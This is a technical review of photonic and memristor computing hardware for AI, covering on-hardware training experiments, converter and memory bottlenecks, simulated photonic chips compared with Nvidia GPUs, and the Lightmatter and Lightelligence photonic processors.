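A year before Jiuzhang 4.0, a "photonic quantum chip" won an award at the same conference. It came from CHIPX, a research institute in Wuxi linked to Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and the start-up Turing Quantum. The summary in OODA Loop's *New Chinese optical quantum chip allegedly 1,000x faster than Nvidia GPUs* (2025) mentions a speed-up of "over a thousandfold" on complex problems. The headline adds the comparison with Nvidia's GPUs and the reference to AI workloads.

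The Quantum Insider's *China’s New Photonic Quantum Chip Promises 1,000-Fold Gains for Complex Computing Tasks* (2025) explains that the chip does classical optical computing with bright light, without entanglement or quantum gates. It therefore isn't a quantum processor in the usual sense, and a quantum speed-up can't explain the factor of 1,000. *PostQuantum.com*'s article *China’s “Photonic Quantum Chip” Is Impressive* calls the coverage "quantum-washing".

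The manufacturing claims are more concrete. According to The Quantum Insider, the pilot line can make 12,000 wafers a year with about 350 chips on each, or 4.2 million chips if all of them work. The number of optical components is still doubtful, because the same article reports more than 1,000 on a wafer, or about three per chip, whereas the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) describes thousands on a single chip.

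None of these accounts links the factor of 1,000 to a research paper, a specific calculation or a particular Nvidia chip. In its summary of the PostQuantum article, quantum.security advises readers to ask for qubit counts, error rates and transparent benchmarks. Qubit counts are irrelevant to a classical optical chip. The useful evidence would be a named AI task, with its accuracy, batch size and running time on both the optical chip and the Nvidia chip.

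## Experiments that train a network on the hardware

Photonic and analogue chips usually run weights that a conventional computer has already calculated. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of unconventional computing hardware, finds that this method still dominates for photonic chips. *Devices, Functions, and Applications of Artificial Neuromorphic Visual Systems* describes the same method for memristors. A few groups have instead made the hardware part of the learning process, which gives more direct evidence about its use in training.

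Most of these groups were trying to improve accuracy rather than speed. Lenses are slightly misaligned, heaters warm nearby components and attenuators differ from one another, so weights that suit a simulated chip may not suit the real one. Han and colleagues cite an optical network whose accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 87.7 to 72.8 per cent because of noise that its simulation left out. Hybrid training, which runs the forward pass on the real optics and the backward pass on a computer, avoided the loss, but the backward pass still needs a simulation of the optics.

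### How the error can travel forwards

Light can do the multiplication in the backward pass because its paths are reciprocal, meaning that a wave changes in the same way whether it travels from A to B or from B to A. Sending the error in through the layer's outputs therefore multiplies it by the layer's matrix with rows and columns swapped. *Experimentally realized in situ backpropagation for deep learning in nanophotonic neural networks* (2022) reports the first demonstration on a photonic chip. The method needs light sources and detectors at both ends, and the two beams must line up precisely.

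*Fully forward mode training for optical neural networks* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to avoid the backward beam. News reports called the Tsinghua University system Taichi-II, after the university's earlier Taichi chip. The method works when the optical path is the same from either end, as it is in the empty space between two parallel planes. The error can then enter where the data entered and still undergo the correct multiplication.

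Suppose a layer has two points, with inputs x₁ and x₂ and adjustable settings m₁ and m₂:

y₁ = 0.8m₁x₁ + 0.3m₂x₂
y₂ = 0.3m₁x₁ + 0.5m₂x₂

The path is symmetric because both cross terms have the factor 0.3. If the errors at the outputs are 0.1 and −0.2, sending them through the same path gives 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = 0.02 and 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.07. If the inputs are 2 and 1, multiplying these results by them gives gradients of 0.04 and −0.07 for the two settings. Real light waves also have a phase, which the researchers measure.

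Nobody needs to know the values 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, because the light does the multiplication in the actual equipment. The measured gradient therefore accounts for the equipment's flaws, unless they break the symmetry. A flaw that did so would make the gradient wrong, so Xue's group checked the symmetry before training.

### What the Tsinghua system learned

The main system fills a laboratory bench and has one optical layer with 160,000 adjustable points. The researchers imitated a deeper network by sending light through this layer repeatedly, changing the settings and recording the result each time. They trained networks of two to eight layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

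| Layers | Accuracy in an ideal simulation | Trained in simulation, run on the optics | Trained on the optics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.2% | 44.0% | 86.5% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 52.4% | 91.0% |
| 6 | 96.0% | 58.4% | 92.3% |
| 8 | 96.0% | 58.8% | 92.5% |

Training on the optical hardware recovered most of the accuracy lost in the transfer from simulation. The task may have been easier than usual, because the group used 30,000 training and 5,000 test pictures, exactly half the standard set, which would be consistent with using only five of the ten categories. The networks had no nonlinear step between layers, so their eight layers are equivalent to a single matrix.

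Loading simulated weights without any correction is a weak baseline. Xue's group also tried hybrid training, the best existing alternative, on a four-layer network that distinguished five handwritten digits. On 500 test images, hybrid training reached 89.4 per cent accuracy without nonlinear steps and 89.6 per cent with them. The new forward method reached 90.4 and 93.0 per cent, which is 1.0 and 3.4 percentage points higher.

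Accuracy was much lower on harder images. A four-layer nonlinear network scored 60.0 per cent on four categories from CIFAR-10 (cars, dogs, frogs and horses) and 59.5 per cent on four from ImageNet, where guessing would score 25 per cent. Each test set had only 200 images, so the scores are uncertain by several percentage points. Taichi's networks, which were trained on a computer, scored far higher on 100 ImageNet categories.

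The group also trained a photonic chip to identify three species of iris from four measurements. The chip multiplies by a 2-by-2 matrix using four attenuators, and the researchers reused it to build a five-layer network. They trained the network on 120 flowers and tested it on 30. Accuracy was 94.2 per cent, compared with 71.7 per cent for weights trained in simulation and 94.7 per cent in an ideal simulation. The measured gradients differed from the simulated ones by 3.5 per cent on average, so analogue gradients can be accurate enough to train a small network.

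### How long the training takes

Xue and colleagues say that with fast commercial modulators and detectors, their method is "poised to surpass" training on GPUs. The equipment they used was much slower. Its light modulators change at most 60 times a second. For the four-layer digit network, which had 10,000 training images, assume that the system handles one image at a time and that each layer needs one new pattern for the data and one for the error. A single pass over the images then takes

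10,000 × 4 × 2 ÷ 60 ≈ 1,330 seconds,

or 22 minutes. The camera makes this optimistic. It records at most 42 frames a second, and measuring the phase takes three exposures, which raises the estimate to 95 minutes. An eight-layer network would take over three hours, and training usually needs many passes. Showing several images side by side would shorten these times.

A GPU could simulate the same optics much faster. The standard method uses Fourier transforms to calculate how light spreads, and by a rough count the whole pass takes about 10 trillion operations. An A100 running at 1 TOPS, a tiny fraction of its peak, would finish in ten seconds. To match that with three exposures per measurement, the optical system would need about 24,000 patterns and camera frames a second. The group already owned a phase modulator that runs at kilohertz speeds, so a large improvement is realistic, but "poised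 to surpass" is a projection for equipment it did not use for training.

A computer also loaded the images, applied the nonlinear functions between layers, and calculated the final error and the gradients from the recorded light. The researchers report that optics and on-site electronics can also calculate the error and gradients. They updated the settings with Adam, a standard algorithm whose running averages need digital memory.

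The paper's most striking figure, 5.40 × 10¹⁸ operations per second per watt, is the efficiency of an already trained system recognising hidden digits with less than one photon per camera pixel, not a measure of training speed.

### The largest network and the most complete chip

In *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, a French-led team (Wang, Müller and colleagues, 2024) used optics to train a far larger network, a Transformer with 1.07 billion weights. Transformers are the type of network behind large language models. They call the result a record for unconventional hardware.

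The optics did only one part of the job. In ordinary backpropagation, the error signal δ for layer l comes from the layer after it:

δₗ = (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁) × slope of the nonlinear function

Direct feedback alignment replaces this with

δₗ = (Tₗ e) × slope of the nonlinear function

where e is the error at the network's output and Tₗ is a fixed random matrix. Surprisingly, the network still learns, because its weights gradually adjust until the random feedback is useful. All the layers can also receive their signals at once. Light scattering through a cloudy material naturally multiplies by a large random matrix, so the team displayed the error on an array of tiny mirrors, shone a laser through the material and recorded the result with a camera.

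GPUs did everything else, including the forward pass and the weight updates. About 330 million weights received the optical signal directly, and most of the rest got their training signal from ordinary backpropagation within each block of layers. Training on 1.2 million tokens of film dialogue took about 20 hours, compared with two hours for ordinary backpropagation. The model learned to produce text in script form, but its lines had little logical connection, mainly because it could process only 24 tokens at a time. Even if each token is counted 24 times in each of the two passes over the text, the 6 × N × D rule gives about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a billionth of the Grok 4 run.

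Wang and colleagues rate the optical device at 1,500 TOPS for under 30 watts. The 2mn rule gives close to the same figure for a million inputs, two million outputs and 340 frames a second. This count is more meaningful here than for an image classifier because the algorithm needs a random matrix. But the language model used only about a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, or 2 million operations per frame instead of 4 trillion.

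The optical method beat ordinary backpropagation on a very large, simple network of 96 layers, taking 13.09 milliseconds per sample instead of 13.39. This speedup probably came more from the algorithm than from the optics. When the team ran the same random-feedback algorithm entirely on the GPU, it was 50 times faster than the optical version for small matrices and 1.9 times faster for the largest that fitted in the GPU's memory. The backpropagation time also implies that the GPU was running at only about 0.4 TOPS, which suggests very small batches. The researchers expect optics to do better at frontier scale, where the error has around 100,000 entries and the random matrix would take up a lot of GPU memory.

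The most complete photonic training result of 2025 and 2026 comes from Nokia Bell Labs in the United States. *Integrated photonic deep neural network with end-to-end on-chip backpropagation training* (Ashtiani, Idjadi and Kim, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) describes a single silicon chip that performs both the forward and backward passes. Unlike earlier photonic chips, it also calculates the slope of the nonlinear function, which backpropagation needs at every layer.

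The network has two inputs, eight hidden neurons and one output, so it has 24 weights. Its harder task was to sort points within a square into two groups arranged like the colours on a two-by-two chessboard. After 40 passes over 50 training points, it was 92.5 per cent accurate, as good as a digital version. Weights trained on a computer gave erratic results on the same chip. A microcontroller stored the data and intermediate results, applied the final nonlinear function and calculated the error. Ashtiani and colleagues call a general photonic processor that can compete with GPUs "a distant goal".

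Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026) at China's Zhejiang University built a more capable network by training it in simulation and then adjusting it using measurements from the hardware. *Time-synthetic optical neural networks with stable programmable gain* describes how they sent light pulses around two fibre loops 40 times, with amplifiers making up for lost light. The network sorted CIFAR-10 pictures with 86.5 per cent accuracy, but conventional software had first extracted features from them, and GPUs processed the measurements during training.

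### Learning in memristors

Memristors seem better suited to training than optical hardware because they can store weights and change them in place. *Edge learning using a fully integrated neuro-inspired memristor chip* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a chip built at Tsinghua University that learns with its own circuits. It is meant for edge devices, such as cars or household appliances, that need to adapt to their surroundings without sending data elsewhere.

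The chip simplifies the weight update. Memristor systems usually write a value, read it back and correct it until it is close enough. This chip uses only the signs of the input, output and error (positive or negative) to determine whether each weight should go up or down. It then applies a voltage pulse to move the weight in that direction and does not check the result. A later measurement of the error will show whether the weight needs another pulse.

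*Hafnium-Based Ferroelectric Post-Moore Electronics* reports that the chip's accuracy on handwritten digits rose from 8.4 per cent, about what guessing would give, to 92.3 per cent. The chip used 35 times less energy than a system with a digital accelerator. However, *A Fully-Integrated Memristor Chip for Edge Learning* (Zhang, Chu and Li, 2024) explains that only the last layer, with 1,000 weights, was trained on the chip. The 78,400 weights in the layer before it were trained elsewhere. In another test, a small car that had learned to follow a light in dark scenes adapted to bright ones by changing only the last layer. This is useful for devices that need small adjustments, but other computers still do most of the training.

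Later memristor experiments have tested other kinds of learning at a small scale. *Actor–critic networks with analogue memristors mimicking reward-based learning* describes a simulated animal that learned the shortest route to a reward, a six-step path, in about 50 attempts. Eighteen memristors held the weights that determined its moves, and in-memory training used 28.2 microjoules.

### Why training is harder than inference

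Tiny weight updates, which short digital formats can round away, are even harder to store in memristors. The Tsinghua devices can reliably hold 32 levels. If those levels cover weights from −1 to 1, each step is about 0.065, far larger than most updates. Using only the sign of the gradient resembles Adam, which also evens out the sizes of updates, but even the smallest reliable pulse can change a weight too much when the network is nearly trained. A computer can keep a precise master copy of the weights and write it to the hardware occasionally, but then the weights are no longer stored only in the analogue memory.

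Noise can hide the gradient. In *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026), researchers estimated gradients by nudging all the weights at random and measuring how the error changed. The signal was 0.022 times as large as the noise. Averaging reduces noise by the square root of the number of measurements, so it would take about 2,000 measurements to make the two equal. The researchers concluded that training from scratch would be little better than a random walk and trained the network on an A100 first, which took 4.7 hours. However, they measured the signal in a nearly trained network, where gradients are smallest, so the start of training might be easier than this suggests.

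Rewriting the weights at every step also takes time. The liquid-crystal modulator in Xue's system takes 17 milliseconds to rewrite 2.3 million 8-bit values, a rate of about 135 megabytes a second. A Rubin GPU's memory is around 140,000 times faster. Some photonic modulators switch tens of billions of times a second, but each one holds a single weight, and electronic memory has to supply each new value.

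Writing to memristors wears them out and can disturb their neighbours. A training run on 20 trillion tokens, with 4 million tokens per step, would update the weights 5 million times. A cell that lasted a million writes would fail a fifth of the way through. Gentle pulses cause less wear than full switching, and the Tsinghua chip uses fewer pulses by changing only one of the two memristors that represent each weight. *Update Disturbance‐Resilient Analog ReRAM Crossbar Arrays for In‐Memory Deep Learning Accelerators* describes devices that resist disturbance from pulses meant for other cells, but the researchers only simulated training with them, on a network of 203,264 weights.

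Finally, intermediate results for the backward pass are difficult to store optically, because a waveguide cannot hold light until the error arrives. An inference chip can pass light straight from one layer to the next, but a chip that trains by backpropagation has to measure and store the signal along the way. Xue's system had to record the light at every layer with a camera. For an eight-layer network, it records 1.28 million amplitudes and as many phases for each picture, or about 2.6 megabytes at one byte per value, although the original clothing pictures have only 784 pixels. Han and colleagues conclude that networks with hundreds of layers would also need ways to restore weakened signals, more precise gradients and calibration that works at scale.

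## Simulations that count the whole system

The networks trained on optical hardware still relied on ordinary computers, cameras and converters, and a photonic accelerator for large models would need such parts too. The most ambitious designs exist only on paper, so researchers estimate their speed and energy use by simulating the complete machine. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026) simulated three kinds of photonic chip in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*. In two long-established designs, the surrounding electronics used much of the energy that the optics saved. A newer design was more energy-efficient than Nvidia's B200 in the simulations.

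### Three chips and two tasks

Each simulated machine has eight cores with 8-by-8 arrays, uses 8-bit numbers and runs at 5 gigahertz. Twelve wavelengths of light pass through each core at once, each carrying different data.

The first design is a mesh of interferometers, like Shen's chip from 2017. The second is a microring weight bank, in which tiny rings beside a waveguide each divert an adjustable share of one wavelength. The third is the crossbar in *Lightening-Transformer* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2023), designed for Transformers. At full use, the crossbar performs 8 × 8 × 8 × 12 = 6,144 multiplications and as many additions per clock cycle, or about 61 TOPS. That is a tenth of an A100's 8-bit peak, so the comparison with GPUs is about energy per operation, not total speed.

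The first task passes four lists of 512 numbers through a layer with fixed weights and 1,024 outputs. The second compares four tokens with 1,024 others in a step of attention, the operation a Transformer uses to relate each token to the others. Each task takes 4 × 512 × 1,024 multiplications, about 2.1 million, which the crossbar could finish in 68 nanoseconds. Any difference in energy between the two therefore comes from how often the matrices change.

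### Converters and precision

Zhu and colleagues calculate the power of a converter as

power = k × 2^b × f

where b is the number of bits, f is the number of conversions per second and k is a constant that depends on the circuit. Each extra bit doubles the power. Going from 4 to 8 bits multiplies it by 16, and going from 4 to 12 bits multiplies it by 256.

Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues give typical values of k at 10 billion conversions per second as 16 femtojoules for a digital-to-analogue converter (DAC) and 50 femtojoules for an analogue-to-digital converter (ADC). The last column below uses these values for an array with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, on the generous assumption that only the converters draw power.

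| Bits | One DAC | One ADC | Highest possible efficiency of the array |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.6 milliwatts | 8 milliwatts | 121 TOPS/W |
| 8 | 41 milliwatts | 128 milliwatts | 7.6 TOPS/W |
| 12 | 655 milliwatts | 2 watts | 0.47 TOPS/W |

At 8 bits, the array's efficiency is already below the 9.7 TOPS/W of a Rubin GPU, whose rating covers the whole chip. Power rises less steeply with precision in *SKYLIGHT* (2026), another simulated design. Its formula divides 2^b by b + 1, so going from 4 to 12 bits multiplies the power by about 98 instead of 256.

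In the simulations by Zhu and colleagues, DACs and modulators used more energy than lasers or data movement, whatever the array size, number of wavelengths or clock speed. Larger arrays and more wavelengths improved efficiency, but extra bits of precision lowered it so sharply that the researchers call the effect a "precision wall".

Engineers have been improving converters for decades, so a sudden leap is unlikely. Meech, Tsoutsouras and Stanley-Marbell (2023), in *The Data Conversion Bottleneck in Analog Computing Accelerators*, examined an earlier prediction that optics could multiply with 100,000 times less energy than an A100. That prediction required converters that use 32 times less energy per bit than the existing ones it started from. For ADCs, that is more than ten times better than the best of 647 published designs. Sharing converters is more practical. If a capacitor beside each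 modulator holds the modulator's voltage, one DAC can set many modulators in turn, so a 64-by-64 array needs 64 DACs for its weights instead of 4,096. The weights then change one row at a time.

Finer converters don't improve accuracy once noise in the optics limits it. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LightMat-HP*, multiplied pairs of numbers with light on a laboratory bench with 14-bit DACs and 12-bit ADCs. They judged the results accurate only up to 5 bits, and with 7-bit numbers the average error was 16 per cent. Their design therefore splits each 10-bit number into two 5-bit slices, using bit slicing as Peking University's equation solver does. This takes four multiplications instead of one, but by the formula above a 10-bit conversion uses 32 times as much energy as a 5-bit one.

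Gong's group used the bench results to design a full system and estimated the power of each part:

| Part | Power (watts) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DACs and ADCs | 86.0 | 50% |
| Digital logic | 36.8 | 22% |
| Lasers | 20.0 | 12% |
| Memory | 15.4 | 9% |
| Scheduling and control | 10.6 | 6% |
| Light detectors | 1.5 | 1% |

The simulated system multiplies 1,024-by-1,024 matrices at 6.65 TOPS, with an efficiency of 0.039 TOPS/W. That matches Nvidia's RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card, but only because the researchers chose the number of photonic units to do so. Adding units would improve the efficiency. However, the matrices were in a 32-bit format, which the photonic system shortened to 10 bits plus a shared scale. An A100 in BF16 is rated at 20 times the simulated system's efficiency.

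### Lasers and memory

A laser must make up for the light lost on the way to the detector. A loss of L decibels multiplies the light required by 10^(L/10), so 3 decibels double it and 20 decibels multiply it by 100. If a detector needs 0.02 milliwatts, roughly the value that Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues use for a billion readings per second, the laser must emit 2 milliwatts to overcome a loss of 20 decibels. Lasers bonded to silicon turn only about 9 per cent of their electricity into light, so this one would draw about 22 milliwatts. With a loss of 30 decibels, it would draw about 220 milliwatts.

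Losses grow quickly with the size of an interferometer mesh because the light passes through one interferometer after another. At 0.23 decibels per interferometer, a path through a 64-by-64 mesh loses 15 decibels, or 97 per cent of the light, and a path through a 128-by-128 mesh loses 30 decibels, or 99.9 per cent. This doubling in size raises the laser power needed for each input about thirtyfold, before accounting for the light being shared among more outputs. Each extra bit of precision also doubles the laser power in the formula that Zhu and colleagues use.

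Memory is a problem for any fast chip, optical or not. In the fixed-layer task, each one-byte weight takes part in only eight operations, two for each of the four inputs. To run at 61 TOPS, the crossbar would need 7.7 terabytes of weights per second. It would therefore use 40 per cent of a Rubin GPU's memory bandwidth to reach 0.35 per cent of the GPU's 8-bit speed. On-chip memory can be that fast, but it is far too small to hold a model with a trillion weights. The GPU has the same problem with small batches, and its main memory could supply weights fast enough for only about 154 TOPS in this task.

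### Attention needs matrices that change

In attention, the model computes a query and a key for each token, both of them lists of numbers. Multiplying queries by keys gives scores for how relevant the tokens are to one another:

scores = QKᵀ

The rows of Q are the queries and the rows of K are the keys. Both matrices depend on the text, so neither exists until the model is running. In an ordinary layer, by contrast, one of the two matrices being multiplied holds the trained weights.

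The interferometer mesh takes too long to load new matrices for attention. Before it can multiply by a new matrix, a computer has to calculate the setting of every interferometer, which takes about 1.5 milliseconds for a 12-by-12 matrix, according to *Lightening-Transformer*. At 5 gigahertz, that is 7.5 million clock cycles. The heaters that apply the settings then take about 10 microseconds to settle. The 512-by-1,024 matrix in the attention task divides into 8,192 blocks, so eight cores would have to reload 1,024 times. Settling alone would take 10 milliseconds, 150,000 times as long as the crossbar needs for the arithmetic. Zhu's group left the mesh out of the attention test.

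A fixed layer has as many blocks, but a computer can work out the settings in advance, and a large batch can use each block many times before the next reload. A batch of four allows less reuse, so even fixed weights are awkward for a slow chip.

Microring banks can change faster, but many of them represent numbers by brightness, which cannot be negative. Each number therefore becomes the difference of two positive ones, and a single product turns into four:

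(x₊ − x₋)(w₊ − w₋) = x₊w₊ − x₊w₋ − x₋w₊ + x₋w₋

According to Zhu and colleagues, this makes the hardware two to four times as complex and energy-hungry.

The Lightening-Transformer crossbar avoids both problems because it doesn't store either matrix. Fast modulators write one number, x, onto one light beam and the other number, y, onto a second. The beams interfere so that one detector receives the square of their sum and another the square of their difference. Subtracting the two readings gives the product:

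(x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy

With x = 3 and y = −2, the detectors read 1 and 25, and the difference is −24, four times the product −6. Other wavelengths of light add their own products on the same detectors. The chip needs no reprogramming, but every number must pass through a converter each time it enters. To limit this conversion overhead, the crossbar sends each signal to a whole row or column of cells. Training changes the weights at every step, so this kind of hardware would suit it too, although neither of the two tasks tests training.

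### How far the result against the B200 goes

The crossbar's advantage over the B200 is in energy per operation, but Zhu and colleagues call it competitive only with the A100 in operations per square millimetre of chip. The B200's 8-bit peak works out to about 5 TOPS/W and Rubin's to nearly twice that, so a chip that is more efficient than the B200 may not be more efficient than Rubin.

The researchers used Nvidia's peak speeds for the GPUs. This makes the comparison harder for the photonic chip, since real programs seldom reach the peak and a GPU would fall far short of it on a batch of four. But the photonic figure is also close to a best case. It comes from SimPhony, a simulator that Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built from measured data on individual components. SimPhony includes the time to reload weights and the energy for four levels of memory, but it assumes that the links between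 cores and chips are always fast enough. It also leaves out the parts of a network that an electronic processor would handle because they are not matrix multiplications.

By 2024 nobody had demonstrated a complete photonic AI chip with several cores, so Yin's group could check its results only against earlier simulations. Its results agreed with the original simulation of Lightening-Transformer, which shows that the two calculations are consistent but not that a real chip would perform the same way. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such simulators treat stray heat, manufacturing variation and drifting wavelengths only approximately. Several of these researchers also designed the winning crossbar. They modelled the older designs in basic form, and later versions may do better.

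### Why other studies reach different answers

The studies differ most in how many operations use each converted number. In *Quantization-aware Photonic Homodyne computing for Accelerated Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Simulation*, Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2026) describe a device they built that multiplies two streams of numbers by interfering two light beams. It handles up to 128 billion numbers per second at about 6 bits of precision. A detector adds up the products before an ADC reads the total, so the ADC can be slow and cheap. But each number entering the device is used in only one multiplication. They project 1.536 TOPS at 520 milliwatts, of which four DACs use 512. That is about 3 TOPS/W, which they note is similar to a modern GPU.

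Even this figure depends on a generous count of operations. The device can multiply complex numbers, which have two components, and the researchers count each complex multiplication and addition as 12 ordinary operations. A digital chip needs only eight, and using that count would lower the efficiency to 2 TOPS/W. Most AI models use real numbers. For those, the device needs only two DACs but does just two operations per step, which gives about 1 TOPS/W, compared with 2.8 for an H100 in FP8. In the experiments, the device processed only 100 million complex numbers per second.

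Zhou's group estimates that sharing each converted number across a 100-by-100 array would raise the efficiency to about 250 TOPS/W. That would be a very large gain, but nobody has built the array. Three of the researchers also co-founded and hold shares in the company Opticore.

Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues modeled large arrays. Their highest estimate, 15 TOPS/W for microrings, requires weights that hold their values without power and more than 100 inputs. Each weight performs 2 billion operations per second at 1 gigahertz, so if a heater draws 2 milliwatts to hold it, the chip can't exceed 1 TOPS/W at any size. Phase-change materials need no holding power, but they wear out and are slow to rewrite, so the 15 TOPS/W estimate suits fixed weights and not attention or training.

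Their lowest estimate, 0.4 TOPS/W, is for a photonic crossbar, a different device from Lightening-Transformer despite the similar name. The crossbar sets weights with light absorbers. In an N-by-N array, only 1/N² of the light from each input reaches a given output, or 1/4,096 in a 64-by-64 array. The case study assumes perfect passive parts, such as waveguides, and leaves out digital memory.

Other simulations are more favourable to optics, partly because of their modelling choices. *SKYLIGHT* reaches 342 TOPS and 23.7 TOPS/W with phase-change weights and lasers that are 20 per cent efficient, about twice the efficiency used in the case study. *Light-Bound Transformers* (2026) reports that a photonic chip running a large image-recognition model used 6.7 times less energy than an A100. The table behind that ratio lists the A100 as using 14,490 microjoules over 0.58 seconds, an average of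 0.025 watts. Any such GPU draws far more than that when idle, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

In *Green Light*, Bhatta and Thakkar (2026) simulated six photonic designs for running Transformers on devices outside data centres. Energy multiplied by running time was about 100 times lower than for an H100. They estimated the GPU's performance from its specifications, used a batch size of one and chose models with at most 350 million weights. Their fastest design needs 7,700 square millimetres of chip, about nine times the area a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure. They warn that memory and reprogramming may narrow the gains for larger models.

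| Study | Precision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 8 bits | Crossbar more energy-efficient than a B200 |
| Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues | 8 bits, weights about 4 | At most 15, 10 and 0.4 TOPS/W |
| Zhou and colleagues | 6 bits | 3 TOPS/W |
| Gong and colleagues | 10 bits | 0.039 TOPS/W |
| *SKYLIGHT* | – | 23.7 TOPS/W |
| Bhatta and Thakkar | 8 bits | Energy × time about 100 times lower than an H100 |

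Large models have one advantage for optics, because their large matrices use each converted number in more operations. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study of optical Transformers in which energy savings appeared mainly with large models and large batches. Meech and colleagues put the threshold for savings at about ten billion weights with current converters. Frontier models are well above that, so the small networks in most experiments may understate how much energy optics could save at full scale.

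### Amdahl's law

A faster core speeds up only the work it does. If it takes over a fraction p of the original running time and does that part s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Under Amdahl's law, the work left on the old hardware limits the overall speedup. If the optical core does 90 per cent of the work and is 10 times as fast as the old hardware, the whole job runs 5.3 times as fast. If the core is 1,000 times as fast, the job runs 9.9 times as fast. Even with an infinitely fast core, the limit is 10, because the remaining 10 per cent still takes as long as before. A 100-fold speedup would require the core to do at least 99 per cent of the work.

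Meech's group applied the law to 27 programs, assuming that an optical accelerator instantly did all Fourier transforms and convolutions, which are common mathematical operations. The median program became only 1.94 times as fast, because these operations had taken up about half its running time. Programs that did almost nothing else became up to 159 times as fast. Meech and colleagues point out that neural networks are a better target than the median program because matrix multiplication makes up most of their arithmetic.

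Zhou's group used its device to help solve a physics equation, and the optics carried out 11 of the 14 matrix multiplications. If each multiplication had taken equally long on a digital chip, an infinitely fast optical core would make all 14 together at most 4.7 times as fast. Similarly, if the lasers and detectors in LightMat-HP used no power, the system's power consumption would fall by only 13 per cent.

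### Could an all-optical chip avoid the converters?

If light could pass from layer to layer without becoming an electrical signal, most of the conversions would disappear. Zhu and colleagues expect greater gains as designs become more fully optical. But a language model receives and returns text as digital data, so conversions at the beginning and end would remain. The chip would also need optical replacements for what the electronics do in between.

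Meech and colleagues list three of these: amplifying signals, preventing outputs from disturbing inputs, and storing information. Nonlinear functions are difficult too. *Photonics for Sustainable Computing* (2024) explains that photonic systems send these steps back to electronics, which also limits their clock speeds to 5 to 10 gigahertz.

Most of the chips that come closest to avoiding converters have fixed masks, which cannot multiply by a matrix the model has just computed. Adding adjustable parts brings back control circuits, tuning energy and calibration time. Hadia and colleagues warn that these can affect the whole system's performance more than the optical core does.

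Memory may be the hardest part to replace. Attention compares each new token with earlier ones, so a language model must store the earlier tokens' keys or recompute them. Research groups have built optical memories of only a few bytes, according to Meech and colleagues. *Photonic sequential logic circuits for stateful intelligence* (2026) reports an optical flip-flop, a circuit that holds one bit, and this one also amplifies its signal to make up for lost light. That is progress on two of the three requirements, but storing a trillion 8-bit weights would take 8 trillion such circuits.

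Converters matter least when the input is already light and the answer is short, as when ACCEL processes a scene directly. Meech and colleagues consider sensor data one of the most promising uses for analogue computing.

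## Complete machines, products and what Chinese developers train on

Simulations can miss faults that appear only in working hardware. In April 2025, *Nature* published measurements of two complete photonic computers, including their converters and control electronics. Lightmatter, in California, built one, and Shen's company Lightelligence, in Shanghai, built the other. Both companies sell products, so there is also evidence of what customers will pay for.

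### Lightmatter's processor

Lightmatter's 2025 photonic processor reaches 65.5 TOPS on about 80 watts. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, it has six chips, 50 billion transistors and about a million photonic components in one package. Its four photonic cores each multiply by a 128-by-128 matrix, so one pass takes 4 × 128 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 operations, and the rated speed is about 500 million passes a second. Because the matrices are programmable, this rating is much more comparable to a digital chip's than a rating calculated for a fixed mask would be.

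The processor runs neural networks accurately despite its analogue noise, partly because of how it represents numbers. Each block of numbers shares one scale factor, set by the largest number in the block. For example, 6, −3 and 0.75 become 1, −0.5 and 0.125, with a shared factor of 6. This makes good use of the converters' limited range, and digital circuits restore the scale afterwards.

The second technique is to amplify the analogue result before converting it. Suppose a converter can output only whole numbers from −127 to 127. It would record a signal of 0.3 as zero. If an amplifier first multiplies the signal by 8, the converter records 2.4 as 2, and dividing by 8 gives 0.25. However, amplification can also push large signals out of range. A signal of 20 would become 160, which the converter would cut to 127, giving a final value of about 15.9.

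The processor ran ResNet image-recognition networks, the 2018 language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games. It also wrote Shakespeare-like text and classified film reviews, according to heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*. These tasks are much more varied than ACCEL's, and programmers can use the standard AI tools PyTorch and TensorFlow with it.

*Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small ResNet on photonic hardware reached 97.8 per cent of its 32-bit digital accuracy on CIFAR-10 without retraining. If the digital version classified 95 of every 100 pictures correctly, the photonic version would get about 93 right, making seven errors instead of five. That is a good result for analogue hardware. Liu's team works for Lightelligence, a competitor of Lightmatter, and describes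 the machine as a demonstration of inference, not training.

Lightmatter compares its processor with digital chips mainly on accuracy. Neither of the new machines is as fast as a data-centre GPU, although Dumé (2025) writes in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* that both match electronic chips in "raw performance". A full Lightmatter rack, with eight servers of eight processors each, would reach about 4,200 TOPS, only slightly more than one Rubin GPU in BF16. Its photonic processors would draw about 5,000 watts, not counting the two conventional processors in each server, compared with 1,800 for the GPU.

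### Lightelligence's PACE

Lightelligence's machine, PACE, has a single 64-by-64 optical matrix and more than 16,000 photonic components. It computes with the brightness of light and doesn't use the timing of the waves, unlike the interference chip that Shen's group built in 2017. Liu's team says this makes the chip easier to calibrate and less sensitive to temperature. PACE's results are accurate to 7.61 bits on average, or about 195 distinguishable levels.

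PACE's main task was to solve optimisation problems such as max-cut, which involves dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In a triangle, at most two of the three links can do so. A network of 64 points can be divided in about 9 × 10¹⁸ ways, so trying them all is impractical.

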